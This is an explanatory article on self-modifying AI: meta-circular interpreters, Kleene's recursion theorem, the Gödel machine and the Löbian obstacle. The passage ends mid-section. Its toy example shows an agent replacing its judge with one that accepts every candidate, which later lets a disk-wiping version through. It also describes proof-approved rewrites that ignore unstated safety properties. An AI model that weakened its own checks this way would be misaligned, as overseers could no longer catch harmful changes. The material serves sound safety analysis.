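# Meta-circular AI architectures: systems that rewrite their own code and evaluators, and whether safety survives

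## What it means for a system to interpret and rewrite itself

A meta-circular AI system can represent, run and rewrite its own program. Sometimes it also rewrites the part that decides whether a change counts as an improvement. This matters for AI safety because the system can edit safety rules inside its program too. The term "meta-circular" comes from programming-language research of the early 1970s, and computer scientists had worked out most of the basic techniques decades before language models existed.

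In current AI systems, "the program" can mean any of several layers. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts self-improving systems by the layer they change: the prompt, a store of memories or skills, the model's weights (the numbers set during training), or the scaffold, which is the ordinary code and instructions around a language model that turn it into an agent. When a system changes any of these layers itself, the change is a self-modification and the resulting version is the successor.

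### Interpreters written in their own language

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. It takes a program's text as data, works out what each expression calls for, and does it. An interpreter for the programming language Lisp can be unusually short when written in Lisp itself, because a Lisp program is a nested list and Lisp is designed to process lists. The expression `(add1 4)`, for example, is both a list of two items and an instruction to add one to four.

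An interpreter is meta-circular if its author wrote it in the language it interprets. In Lisp-like pseudocode, for a small language whose functions take one argument each, the core looks like this:

```
(define (evaluate exp env)
  (cond ((number? exp)  exp)
        ((symbol? exp)  (lookup exp env))
        ((if? exp)      (if (evaluate (test exp) env)
                            (evaluate (then-part exp) env)
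                            (evaluate (else-part exp) env)))
        ((lambda? exp)  (make-function exp env))
        (else           (apply-function
                            (evaluate (operator exp) env)
                            (evaluate (operand exp) env)))))

(define (apply-function f arg)
  (if (built-in? f)
      (call-built-in f arg)
      (evaluate (body f)
                (extend (env-of f) (parameter f) arg))))
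```

Here `env` is the environment, a table that gives the current value of each variable, and `lambda` is Lisp's word for an expression that creates a function. The expression `((lambda (x) (add1 x)) 4)` is not one of the special forms, so `evaluate` treats it as a function call. It evaluates the operator, which yields a function with parameter `x` and body `(add1 x)`, and then the operand, which yields 4. `apply-function` extends the environment so that `x` stands for 4 and passes the body back to `evaluate`. The body calls the built-in function `add1`, which returns 5. The two procedures keep calling each other until only numbers, variables and built-in operations remain.

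Reynolds (1998) coined the word "meta-circular" for interpreters of this sort, partly as a complaint, in *Definitional Interpreters for Higher-Order Programming Languages*, first published in 1972. The code above uses `if` to explain `if`. This gives a complete and concise description to someone who already understands the host language (the one that runs the interpreter), but someone who misunderstands the host language will misunderstand the interpreted language in the same way. For example, when the test in an `if` comes out as 3, which is neither true nor false, the interpreted language does whatever the host does, and the code doesn't specify what that is.

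A programmer can fix that problem with an explicit check. The order of evaluation is harder to control. For example, `((lambda (x) 7) (loop-forever))` applies a function that ignores its argument to an expression that never finishes. The program runs forever in languages that evaluate the argument before applying the function ("call by value"), but returns 7 in languages that evaluate it only if the function uses it ("call by name"). The interpreter above takes on its host language's rule, so the same interpreter code can give either result. Reynolds removed this dependence only by transforming the interpreter into a quite different program.

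The lesson also applies to any system that describes itself in its own terms. The description will agree with the system, but this is weak evidence that either is correct, since both depend on the same unstated behaviour of the host. A fault in the host appears in the description as normal operation.

Programmers have since extended the term "meta-circular" beyond interpreters. The wiki entry *Meta-Circular* applies it to any program that computes or reasons about the meaning of programs in its own system, and this wider sense is the one that fits AI.

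### Reflection: when an edit to the description changes the system

The interpreter above can run a copy of itself, and the copy can run another, but this gives a program no control over the interpreter that is actually running it. Smith's (1982) MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, gives two examples. If the real interpreter has given a variable a value, the meta-circular copy cannot look it up. If the program the copy is running contains an instruction to quit, the copy does not quit when it reaches it. A self-description can therefore be accurate and still have no effect on the system it describes. Smith compares this to a canoeist who works out, after a spill, how to lean when leaving an eddy, and then capsizes the same way next time.

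The missing element is what Smith calls causal connection, and it has to run both ways. The description must reflect the system's actual state, and an edit to the description must change what the system does next. Smith built a dialect of Lisp, 3-Lisp, that meets both requirements. In addition to ordinary functions, it has reflective procedures, which run one level up, as if they were part of the interpreter. When a program calls one, 3-Lisp passes it the unevaluated arguments, the current environment, and the continuation, which is a record of what remains to be done after the current step. The reflective procedure can inspect and change these. Smith's example is a debugging tool that changes a variable's value in a half-finished computation and edits the continuation so that a function's result bypasses the function that called it. When the tool finishes, the computation resumes from the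 edited structures.

A reflective procedure is itself a program, so something must run it, and it too may call reflective procedures. Smith therefore defined 3-Lisp as an infinite tower of interpreters, in which the first runs the user's program, the second runs the first, and so on. A real machine can still implement this because, above some finite level, every interpreter only runs an unmodified copy of itself. The implementation can skip those levels and create one only when a program uses it.

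The tower illustrates reflection more than it explains it. In *Construction of the Reflective Tower Based on Open Implementations*, De Volder and Steyaert object that accounts of the tower tend to assert that its levels "somehow" connect, without explaining how. Wand and Friedman (1988), in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, set out to describe the tower without using reflection. Smith held that a designer has to build causal connection into the core of a language and cannot add it later as an ordinary program.

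AI agents get the same effect more crudely. An agent whose scaffold is a folder of Python files can edit those files, and the changes take effect when the process restarts. Smith observed that when a system steps back to examine one of its levels, the examination relies on new background machinery that the system is not examining at that moment. This applies to AI agents as much as to 3-Lisp.

### How a program gets hold of its own text

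An agent with access to its own source files can read them. A program can also obtain its complete source without reading any file, though this is less obvious. It cannot do this just by storing a quotation of its full text, because the quotation would be part of that text and would have to contain a copy of itself, and so on without end.

The way out is to use one piece of text twice. A quine is a program that takes no input and produces its own source, and a short one in Lisp runs:

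```
((lambda (code) (list code (list 'quote code)))
 '(lambda (code) (list code (list 'quote code))))
```

In Lisp, an apostrophe quotes what follows, so the interpreter treats it as data. The second line is a quoted copy of the first line's function. The function takes that copy and builds a list of the copy followed by a quoted version of it. That list is the whole program. The text is used once as instructions and once as data, so the regress never starts. Zhang and colleagues point out that the mathematician John von Neumann had found the same arrangement in the 1940s for machines that build machines. In his design, the machine carries a tape that describes it. A constructor follows the tape as instructions, a copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the offspring receives the duplicate.

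A program that prints its own text is the simplest case of a general result, Kleene's second recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene published in 1938. The theorem and its proof took up two lines of a short note, according to *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010). *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) states that for any program A that takes two inputs, a program text and something else, there is a program R such that running R on an input w has the same effect as running A on R's own text and w. So if a program can do something with another program's text, it is possible to write a program that does the same thing with its own.

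To prove this, let S(p, t) be the text of the program that runs p with its first input fixed at t. Let e be a program that takes t and w, builds the text S(t, t), and runs A on that text and w. Let R be S(e, e). Running R on w means running e on e and w. This builds the text S(e, e), which is R, and runs A on R and w.

Hartley Rogers later proved an equivalent version of Kleene's recursion theorem. Fenner notes that some authors confuse the two, and Zhang and colleagues print Rogers's version under Kleene's name. It states that for every computable procedure f that turns program texts into program texts, there is a program R that behaves exactly as f(R) does. If f revises programs, then there is some program whose behaviour f leaves unchanged, however much of the text it rewrites. The theorem shows only that such a program exists, and there is no reason to expect it to be useful or safe.

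The theorem also guarantees only that a self-accessing program can be built for any task. An existing program, such as a given language model, may be nothing like it. Zhang and colleagues want to ground self-improving AI in Kleene's theorem, but they find no evidence that current models have complete access to their own workings, and they call what the models do have "quasi-introspection".

### Two meanings of "evaluator"

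In the Lisp tradition, "evaluator" is another word for interpreter. The University of Washington course notes *Eval and Apply; Meta-circular Interpreters* describe the evaluator as the program that determines what expressions in a language mean. In AI, an evaluator is usually something that scores, such as a test suite, a reward model, or a second language model with a marking scheme. From here on, "interpreter" means the program that runs programs, and "judge" means the part of a system that scores or approves the system's behaviour or proposed changes.

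Discussions of self-modifying AI slide between the two for understandable reasons. Both are ordinary programs that a system might hold a copy of and edit, and in an agent the same language model may carry out the instructions and then grade the result. The construction in Zhang and colleagues' paper needs both and keeps them apart. A simulator runs the program's own text for a limited number of steps, an evaluation function scores the run, and a modifying function rewrites the text in the light of the score. (The step limit is there because a simulation without one might never end, and the theorem requires a procedure that always finishes.)

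The interpreter and the judge are also connected, which matters for safety because an edit to the interpreter can disable the judge without changing the judge's code. Suppose a judge ends with the line `(if (passes? candidate) 'accept 'reject)`. If the interpreter is changed so that `if` always takes the first branch, the judge will accept everything. Editing the judge changes only which programs survive, not what any program means. "The system can rewrite its evaluator" could refer to either kind of edit, so readers need to check which is meant.

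### Safety properties and persistence

A safety property is a condition on behaviour that every version of a system is meant to satisfy, such as never deleting a file outside the working folder. It applies to every input the system might receive, including those nobody has tried, and two programs with quite different code may both satisfy it.

Let S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on be the successive versions of a system that rewrites itself. A safety property P persists at step n if Sₙ₊₁ has P whenever Sₙ does. If S₀ has P and P persists at every step, then every version has P. Because the definition is conditional, a system that was unsafe from the start has not failed at persistence.

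Small risks add up over many changes. If each change had an independent 1% chance of losing the property, the chance of keeping it through a hundred changes would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. So when a system changes itself often, a low risk per change is a poor substitute for a guarantee.

### A toy program with an editable judge

A small program that tidies a folder of files illustrates the difficulty. Its safety property, as above, is that it never deletes anything outside that folder. The program has three functions.

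```
(define (solve task)              ...)  ; tidies the folder
(define (judge program candidate) ...)  ; returns true or false
(define (revise program)          ...)  ; returns an edited copy

(define (step program)
  (let ((candidate ((revise-of program) program)))
    (if ((judge-of program) program candidate)
        candidate
        program)))
```

The procedure `step` stays fixed and runs repeatedly. Each time, it uses the current version's `revise` to produce a candidate and the current version's `judge` to accept or reject it. An accepted candidate replaces the current version. The original `judge` runs the candidate's `solve` on a hundred test tasks in a sealed-off copy of the computer. It returns true if the candidate does at least as well as the current version and deletes nothing outside the folder.

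Suppose first that only `solve` is editable. Every candidate then faces the same hundred tests. A new `solve` can still lose the property. For example, it might delete outside files only when a filename contains an accented letter, and it would pass if no test has such a filename. But the standard cannot drop, so a `solve` that deletes an outside file during one of the tests fails at the thousandth step just as it would have at the first.

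If `revise` is also editable, an edit that touches only `revise` passes automatically, because the judge runs only `solve`. Over time `revise` may get much better at producing candidates that score well, and some of those will fit the hundred tests closely but behave badly elsewhere. A stronger search is more likely to find such candidates, even though the tests have not changed.

With all three functions editable, the following candidate becomes possible. It leaves `solve` and `revise` exactly as they were and replaces the judge with this:

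```
(define (judge program candidate) true)
```

The original judge evaluates the candidate, as it should. It runs `solve` on the hundred tests and returns true because the score is unchanged and there are no stray deletions. From the next step on, the new judge is used instead, and it returns true for every candidate, including one whose `solve` wipes the disk.

The safety property survived that edit, since the successor's `solve` is the old `solve` and deletes nothing outside the folder. The harm comes one or fifty steps later, with a change that the original judge would have rejected. When the judge is editable, checking each new version's behaviour against the safety property is therefore not enough, and the judge's ability to reject bad candidates must be preserved too. `revise` can weaken the judge without any hostile aim. Running a hundred tests is slow, so an edit that drops the slowest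 few can seem reasonable.

An obvious repair is to have the old judge test the new one by feeding it known bad candidates and checking that it rejects them. That would catch the judge that always returns true, but it would miss one that rejects those samples and accepts everything else. This is the accented-filename problem again, now in the judge itself. Forbidding edits to `judge` also works, but it keeps whatever faults the original judge has. A more ambitious approach is to require a proof about all the verdicts the new judge could give. The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof, takes this kind of approach. Some recent agents instead let the judge change along with everything else.

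### The claim to be tested

The claim at issue is that no meta-circular AI system can guarantee that a safety property persists through self-modification. Taken literally, it is false, because if `revise` always returns the program unchanged, every property provably persists. The claim is interesting for systems whose revisions are open-ended and for properties that must also hold on untested inputs.

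The claim that no open-ended self-modifying system can be guaranteed safe is also weaker than the claim that such systems will become unsafe, though people often confuse the two. If every function in the toy program were editable but `revise` only ever happened to correct spelling in the comments, the program would tidy its folder harmlessly for as long as it ran. But nothing in `judge` or `step` would rule out the fatal edit, so an observer who knew only those two parts could not guarantee the program's safety. Different evidence bears on each claim. An experiment in which an agent loses a safety property shows that this can happen, and perhaps how often, for agents built in that way. It does not show that every design must share the weakness. A single open-ended system with a sound proof covering all its future versions would refute the claim about guarantees, but a thousand uneventful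 self-modifications would not.

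## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that approves rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will be a net benefit over the rest of its lifetime. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) set out the design, which is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 built formal statements that refer to themselves. The machine uses a proof where the toy program used a hundred tests.

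Schmidhuber chose this design more for performance than for safety. A machine with one lifetime to collect reward cannot test a long-term strategy by following it, because the test would use up the lifetime. A proof can show early whether the strategy works. He let the machine edit its own judge because earlier designs by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter had a fixed search procedure, and he objected that such a procedure keeps its inefficiencies forever. He put the typical slowdown at far more than a factor of 10^1000.

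### The parts and the axioms

The machine runs for T time steps. At step t, its whole memory is a string of bits, s(t), and the state of its environment is Env(t). Part of the memory holds the program, p, which initially runs two components in parallel. Bas Steunebrink, who later worked on building a Gödel machine, called them the solver and the searcher in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. The solver interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The searcher looks for proofs. A scheduler divides the time between them, and the machine can rewrite all three.

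The designer also supplies a utility function, u, which gives the value of being in a certain state. The usual choice is expected future reward:

```
u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + ... + r(T)  |  s, Env ]
```

Here r(t) is the reward that arrives as an input at step t, and E[ ... | s, Env ] is the average over possible futures, weighted by probability, given the present memory and world. Searching for proofs leaves less time to earn reward, and the sum already accounts for this.

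The searcher derives its proofs from a set of axioms, A, in the starting program. Hardware axioms state how each step changes the memory. In Schmidhuber's example, the instruction pointer, which tracks the machine's place in its program, goes up by one at each step unless a certain bit signals a jump. Reward axioms specify the value of inputs and the resources that computations use. In one example, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. Environment axioms limit how the world can respond, ranging from "some computable process" to a complete prediction. The remaining axioms cover arithmetic and probability, the utility function, and the initial contents of memory.

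Those initial contents include the program's own text but, as with a quine, this isn't circular. The hardware axioms give an explicit account of the host, which Reynolds found missing from meta-circular interpreters. If that account is wrong, the machine can't discover the error from within its own logic.

### How the searcher looks for a proof

The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques that each build a proof line by line. One instruction appends an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. If the rule does not fit those lines, the searcher abandons the technique. No instruction lets a technique add an arbitrary line, so every finished proof follows the rules and needs no separate check.

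A technique can also record an observation as a theorem, for example that bits 6 to 9 of memory are 1001 at step 7,775,555. This is useful because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it outputs. But reading memory also changes memory, so the instruction first checks that the bits will stay the same while it reads them.

The searcher gives shorter techniques more time. If the language has K instructions, a technique w that is n instructions long has probability P(w) = K^−n. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2^−i, for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. A technique with probability 1/8 first runs in phase 3, for one step, and can run for up to 128 steps in phase 10. If a technique w needs f steps to produce a proof, the whole search takes on the order of f/P(w) steps.

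Schmidhuber can call the search optimal because 1/P(w) is a constant for a given technique, and complexity theory ignores constant factors. But the constant can be enormous. With 16 instructions to choose from, a technique 30 instructions long has 1/P(w) = 16^30, or about 10^36. The machine may later rewrite its searcher to run faster, but the original searcher must find the first such rewrite at its original speed.

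### The target theorem and the switch

While it builds a proof, a technique also writes a candidate program called `switchprog`, which would carry out the rewrite. The machine runs `switchprog` only if the proof ends in a target theorem, which has this form:

```
u[ s(t1) ⊕ (switchbit(t1) = 1), Env(t1) ]
        >  u[ s(t1) ⊕ (switchbit(t1) = 0), Env(t1) ]
```

Here t1 is a particular time step in the near future. `switchbit` is one bit of memory, which starts at 0, and setting it to 1 commits the machine to running `switchprog`. The sign ⊕ means "with this bit overwritten", so s(t1) ⊕ (switchbit(t1) = 1) is the memory as it will be at t1, except that `switchbit` is 1. The inequality therefore holds if, at t1, the machine can expect more utility from handing control to `switchprog` than from carrying on as before. `switchprog` does not appear by name in the formula because it is already part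 of the memory s(t1).

The `check` instruction performs the switch. It tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem and whether enough time remains before t1. If so, it sets `switchbit` to 1, waits until t1 has passed, and hands control to `switchprog`. The delay is necessary because the theorem is about the machine's state at one moment, and checking a proof takes time. In the starting program, only `check` can trigger a rewrite. `switchprog` can then overwrite all of p, including `check`.

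### Why one proof covers every later rewrite

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that any rewrite the machine makes in this way has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. If `switchbit` stays at 0, the searcher continues and may find a better rewrite in an hour or a year. The right-hand side of the inequality, the utility of not switching, already includes the expected value of all those later rewrites. So if waiting were the better choice, the inequality would be false.

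This mostly restates the target theorem, and "optimal" here means only that the rewrite beats whatever this searcher would have gone on to do in the time left. A far better program may exist that the searcher would never have found.

The theorem also needs a stronger assumption than the one Schmidhuber gives. He assumes that A is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, but the argument requires A to be sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. A consistent theory can still prove falsehoods, for instance if its hardware axioms describe a different chip.

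The left-hand side of the inequality is similarly broad. It gives the utility of everything that happens after the switch, including any rewrites made by the successor and by its own successors. A proof that a change is good therefore already accounts for all the later changes it leads to. The machine doesn't need a second evaluator to check the first, or a third to check the second. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the meta-levels into one.

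A Gödel machine could make the toy program's fatal edit only after proving that adopting a judge that accepts anything would increase its total expected reward. No such proof should exist if wiping the disk reduces reward and the new judge would eventually accept a program that wipes it.

### A rewrite the machine makes and one it refuses

Schmidhuber mentions a world where the best strategy is to keep pressing a lever. Suppose each press earns 1 unit of reward, the machine can press at most once per step, and 1,000 steps remain at t1. The solver and the searcher alternate steps, and the solver presses the lever on each of its turns. If nothing changes, the machine will earn 500 units.

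The searcher now finds a `switchprog` that replaces the entire program with a loop that presses the lever at every step. Installing it takes 10 steps, so switching earns 990. To prove the target theorem, the machine must also show that no later rewrite could do better. Suppose the axioms imply that finding another proof would take at least 20 steps and installing any rewrite at least 10. If the machine waited, it would earn 10 during the 20 steps of searching, nothing during the 10 steps of installation, and at most 970 afterward, for a total of at most 980. Waiting longer would earn no more. Since 990 is more than 980, the target theorem is provable and the machine switches.

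Suppose instead that the searcher first finds a clumsier version that takes 50 steps to install, and that it would find the quick version 20 steps later. The clumsy version earns 950 and the present program earns 500, so a rule that compared only those two would accept the clumsy version. But continuing to search earns 980, so the target theorem is false. A sound theory cannot prove it, and the machine keeps searching.

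The rewrite the machine does make deletes its own proof searcher. It will never rewrite itself again, since any further thinking in this world would waste steps. Schmidhuber accepts this outcome and classes worlds where a machine gains by "becoming dumb" as uninteresting. This example shows that the design preserves the proof requirement only while doing so increases the machine's expected utility.

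### What the utility function leaves out

If the axioms are true and the theory is sound, then every rewrite is good according to the utility function in force at the time. But a rewrite can still remove a safety property. Suppose the lever drives a pump that overheats if the machine presses it on two steps in a row. The original program never did that, because every second step went to the searcher. The new loop does it constantly. The rewrite removed the safety property even though the proof was correct, because the designer had never included the pump in the utility function.

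The same could happen on a larger scale. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a lifetime of 100 years spends 10 of them building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. A proof that this raises total reward would permit it, even if people were using those resources, unless u counts their loss. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine make any change it can prove is no worse. A rewrite could then damage something that u ignores without bringing any gain.

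The designer could put the safety property into the utility function u, for example as a penalty of 10,000 for overheating the pump. The machine would then reject the loop, but it would still accept a rewrite that earns 300 more reward with a 1% chance of overheating the pump, because the expected penalty is only 100. Schmidhuber's framework also permits a utility function based on the worst case, which would count the full 10,000 and block that rewrite. With either function, the designer must state the safety property formally and completely, and the proof cannot show that the designer has done so.

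### Missing proofs and false axioms

Some useful rewrites have no proof. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent theory of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a rewrite whose value depends on such a statement can never be proved useful. Other rewrites have proofs that are too long to find in the time available. The machine makes none of these rewrites. Schmidhuber answers that human programmers face the same limits, and that undecidability results about infinite classes of programs matter little to a machine with a finite life. For safety, a missed improvement is a tolerable failure because the old program keeps running, though this can also be harmful, for instance when the unproven change would have repaired a fault.

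False axioms are more dangerous because they can make the machine act. Suppose installing the lever loop takes 600 steps, but the hardware axioms imply it takes 10. The machine derives the same target theorem by the same valid steps, switches, and earns 400 instead of the 500 it would have earned by not switching. Real hardware also makes occasional errors. Schmidhuber suggests a probabilistic version of the machine to handle these, in which theorems hold only with some stated probability. This is more realistic, but it guarantees only a low risk per rewrite, and low risks add up over many rewrites.

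### When the machine may change its own judge

The utility function, the axioms and the searcher are all part of p, so the machine can edit them under the same rule as everything else. It may adopt a new utility function only if the resulting future has higher utility under the present one. This could happen if, for example, the new function led to the same decisions but took less time to compute. The same rule applies to a common worry, that the machine might adopt a bogus utility function that assigns huge rewards for nothing. It can't do so merely because of those rewards, since they have no value under the present function.

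Changes to the axioms work similarly. Schmidhuber's example is a machine that adds theorems it has already derived as new axioms, so that it doesn't have to derive them again. For the searcher, the simplest change is to double the speed of one subroutine. To justify this, the machine only needs to prove that the time saved is worth more than the few steps the edit takes. It does not need to calculate its expected lifetime reward.

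So the old judge evaluates the new one by the whole future it would bring about. This test is much stricter than the toy program's sample tests, but it is only as good as the old judge's standard. If the original utility function omits the pump, a successor that also omits it can pass every comparison.

### Attempts to build one

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. The most direct attempt came from Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber described it in "A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations", a short paper in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011). Their version of the target theorem compares "wait until time t, then run `switchprog`" with "run the scheduler as usual".

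Steunebrink and Schmidhuber described two ways to search for such theorems. The machine can derive theorems from the axioms until one matches. Or it can generate a promising candidate, perhaps with compiler optimisation techniques, and then run both alternatives on a copy of its state until it can show which is better or time runs out.

They also needed a language in which a running program can inspect and change all of itself. They wrote a special virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) for this, but noted that two nested meta-circular interpreters would also work, though slowly. They ultimately wanted a Gödel machine in assembly language, the processor's own instructions in readable form, where programs can already read and overwrite themselves. Someone would then have to write axioms for the processor's entire instruction set.

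Their paper calls adding a searcher to an existing program "always harmless", because until the first rewrite the searcher takes only a fixed share of processing time, which a faster computer can make up for. This is true of speed, but after the first rewrite everything depends on the utility function, and they warned that a badly chosen one would lead the machine towards a "poor" program.

By October 2013 Steunebrink had a working system called Sleight, and he told Muehlhauser that the technical problem of self-inspection at any moment was solved. Sleight replaces the infinite tower of 3-Lisp with a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program can pause and examine itself at about 50 million points per second, and it can edit its own variables and its record of unfinished function calls. The program can easily cripple itself this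 way, but it cannot crash the virtual machine.

The proving half was unfinished. Steunebrink was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs, so that a program inside Sleight could reason about them. Automated theorem provers usually assume that what they reason about does not change. A Gödel machine's prover has to reason about running code that has limited time and memory and includes the prover itself. Better provers would shorten the search for a proof, but they would not supply true axioms about the processor and the world around it, or a complete utility function.

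Steunebrink also doubted that anyone could start such a machine and simply wait, because a growing AI system would probably need people to test and correct it along the way, as children do. Most later builders of self-improving agents went further and dropped the proof requirement. As Zhang and colleagues observe, they now rely on benchmarks and statistical estimates, including in the Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines.

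### What a theorem about an unbuilt machine can establish

Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the theory of general AI, calls the model "theoretically optimal under certain assumptions". Such a theorem can count against a claim of impossibility even if nobody builds the machine, provided its assumptions can all be true at once. The theorem also shows that an editable evaluator does not by itself make the system fail, since the old evaluator can require a proof about everything the new one will do.

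But the optimality theorem would hold even for a machine that never proved a target theorem and so never rewrote itself. The result matters only if a machine can find proofs for rewrites worth making. Zhang and colleagues argue that their self-improving program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and that the optimality theorem therefore applies to it, but their program would also have to find such proofs for the result to matter.

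The lever example meets the condition, but in a trivial world where the machine rewrites itself only once. Continued self-improvement is harder because the machine's successor will also act on proofs. To show that the successor will do well, the machine needs some assurance that what the successor proves is true. If both reason from the same axioms, the machine is in effect using its theory to show that whatever the theory proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, severely limits how far any theory can do that.

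## Why a proof-based system has difficulty trusting its successor

The logician Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied it to self-modifying agents in a 2013 draft, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". The Löbian obstacle is the difficulty a proof-based agent has in trusting a successor that reasons from the same axioms. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build successors that share its key properties and are willing to do the same, like identical tiles covering a floor.

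### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. The notation T ⊢ A means that T proves the statement A. A proof is a finite string that a program can check, and arithmetic can describe what programs do, so T can express the claim "T proves A", which logicians write as □A. T ⊢ A is a statement about T, made from outside it, while □A is a sentence in T's own language that T may or may not be able to prove.

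An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns the sentence ¬□(0 = 1), which states that T is consistent:

```
If T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□(0 = 1).
```

Löb's theorem applies to any statement A:

```
If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.
```

The sentence □A → A means "if T proves A, then A is true". By Löb's theorem, T proves this sentence only when it also proves A, though someone who believes T's axioms might expect T to prove it for every A. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where A is 0 = 1. There, □A → A amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so a theory that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1.

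### A proof of Löb's theorem

The proof relies on three facts about □:

- **Necessitation:** if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. Given a finished proof, T can verify each step.
- **Axiom K:** T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). A proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A join into a proof of B.
- **Axiom 4:** T ⊢ □A → □□A. T can prove in general that it can verify any proof it has.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. The trick that lets a quine print its own text also gives, for any sentence A, a sentence L such that T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → A). Informally, L means "if T proves this sentence, then A is true". T proves each line below.

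```
 1.  □A → A                  the assumption
 2.  L → (□L → A)            half of the definition of L
 3.  □(L → (□L → A))         from 2, by necessitation
 4.  □L → □(□L → A)          from 3, by axiom K
 5.  □L → (□□L → □A)         from 4, by axiom K
 6.  □L → □□L                axiom 4
 7.  □L → □A                 from 5 and 6
 8.  □L → A                  from 7 and 1
 9.  L                       from 8, by the other half of the definition
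10.  □L                      from 9, by necessitation
11.  A                       from 8 and 10
```

Lines 2 to 7 show that a proof of L would yield a proof of A. They hold for any A and do not use the assumption. Line 8 uses the assumption to go from "A has a proof" to "A is true". Line 8 is what L states, so T has proved L, and A follows.

The proof does not depend on the content of A, so if T could prove "if T proves that wiping the disk is safe, then wiping it is safe", T would also prove that wiping the disk is safe.

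### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the file-tidying program wants to install a successor that acts only on proofs. Before taking any action a, the successor must prove Safe(a) in its theory, T′. Safe(a) states that a and all its later effects delete nothing outside the folder. If the successor finds no proof, it does nothing, which is safe. The present version reasons in T and tries to show that the successor will be safe:

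```
1.  If the successor takes action a, then T′ proves Safe(a).
2.  If T′ proves Safe(a), then Safe(a) is true.
3.  Therefore, if the successor takes action a, Safe(a) is true.
```

Line 1 follows from the successor's code, but the difficulty is in proving line 2. If T′ is the same theory as T, line 2 has the form □A → A, which T can prove only for actions it can already prove safe. T therefore cannot prove line 2 for wiping the disk unless it also proves the false statement that wiping the disk is safe.

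The program might instead try to prove that the successor will never find a proof that wiping the disk is safe. But an inconsistent theory proves every statement, so proving that T lacks a proof of even one statement would prove that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the program cannot prove this within T unless T is inconsistent.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive the obstacle for agents that compare expected utilities. Their agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests actions. Each suggestion must come with a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The designers can see that this agent does no worse than its fallback, provided its theory is sound. The agent cannot make the same argument about a successor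 of the same design, because the argument assumes that the theory is sound. If the theory proved this assumption, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that the successor's fallback is the worst of all possible policies. Fallenstein and Soares show that a Gödel machine has the same problem when it tries to rewrite itself as another Gödel machine with the same theory.

The agent could avoid line 2 by working out every action the successor will ever take and checking each one, but it could only do this if the successor were no smarter than itself. Soares and Fallenstein make this point in their *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work took place. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named it the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is to predict minds smarter than one's own. In Vingean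 reflection, an agent instead judges a successor from its general design. The wiki entry *Vingean reflection* uses the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for moves and had good reason to believe that it was trying to win.

### Three generations of weaker theories

Löb's theorem allows a theory to prove that a weaker one is reliable. Let T₀ be standard set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every statement A, the axiom "if T₀ proves A, then A". Let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁. Three generations of the file-tidying program can use these theories in descending order.

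Generation 1 reasons in T₂. It reads generation 2's code and finds that generation 2 acts only when T₁ proves an action safe. The extra axioms of T₂ state that what T₁ proves is true, so generation 1 concludes that every action of generation 2 will be safe, and installs it. One of those actions may be to install generation 3, so generation 1 does not need to examine generation 3 separately.

Generation 2 reasons in T₁ and approves generation 3, which uses T₀, in the same way. Generation 3 can still tidy files and install a program that proves nothing, like the lever-pressing loop. But it has no axiom that would let it approve a successor that reasons in full set theory.

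Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent starting from T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times by this method, and even correcting the spelling in a comment counts as a rewrite. Starting from T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ allows more rewrites, but each generation can still prove less than its parent could. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied versions of this tower that continue past all the finite levels. An agent that starts at the first infinite level does not have to fix the number of rewrites in advance, but its first rewrite takes it to some finite level, which limits how many more it can make.

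A simpler option is never to change the part that checks proofs. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. It could require a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and separately compare the text of the two versions to confirm that the replacement mechanism is unchanged. The designers would then need to establish the checker's soundness only once, from outside the system, but the system could never improve its checker.

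### The procrastination paradox

If an agent's theory includes an axiom stating that successors with the same theory are reliable, Löb's theorem shows that the theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use a story to illustrate the problem without formal logic.

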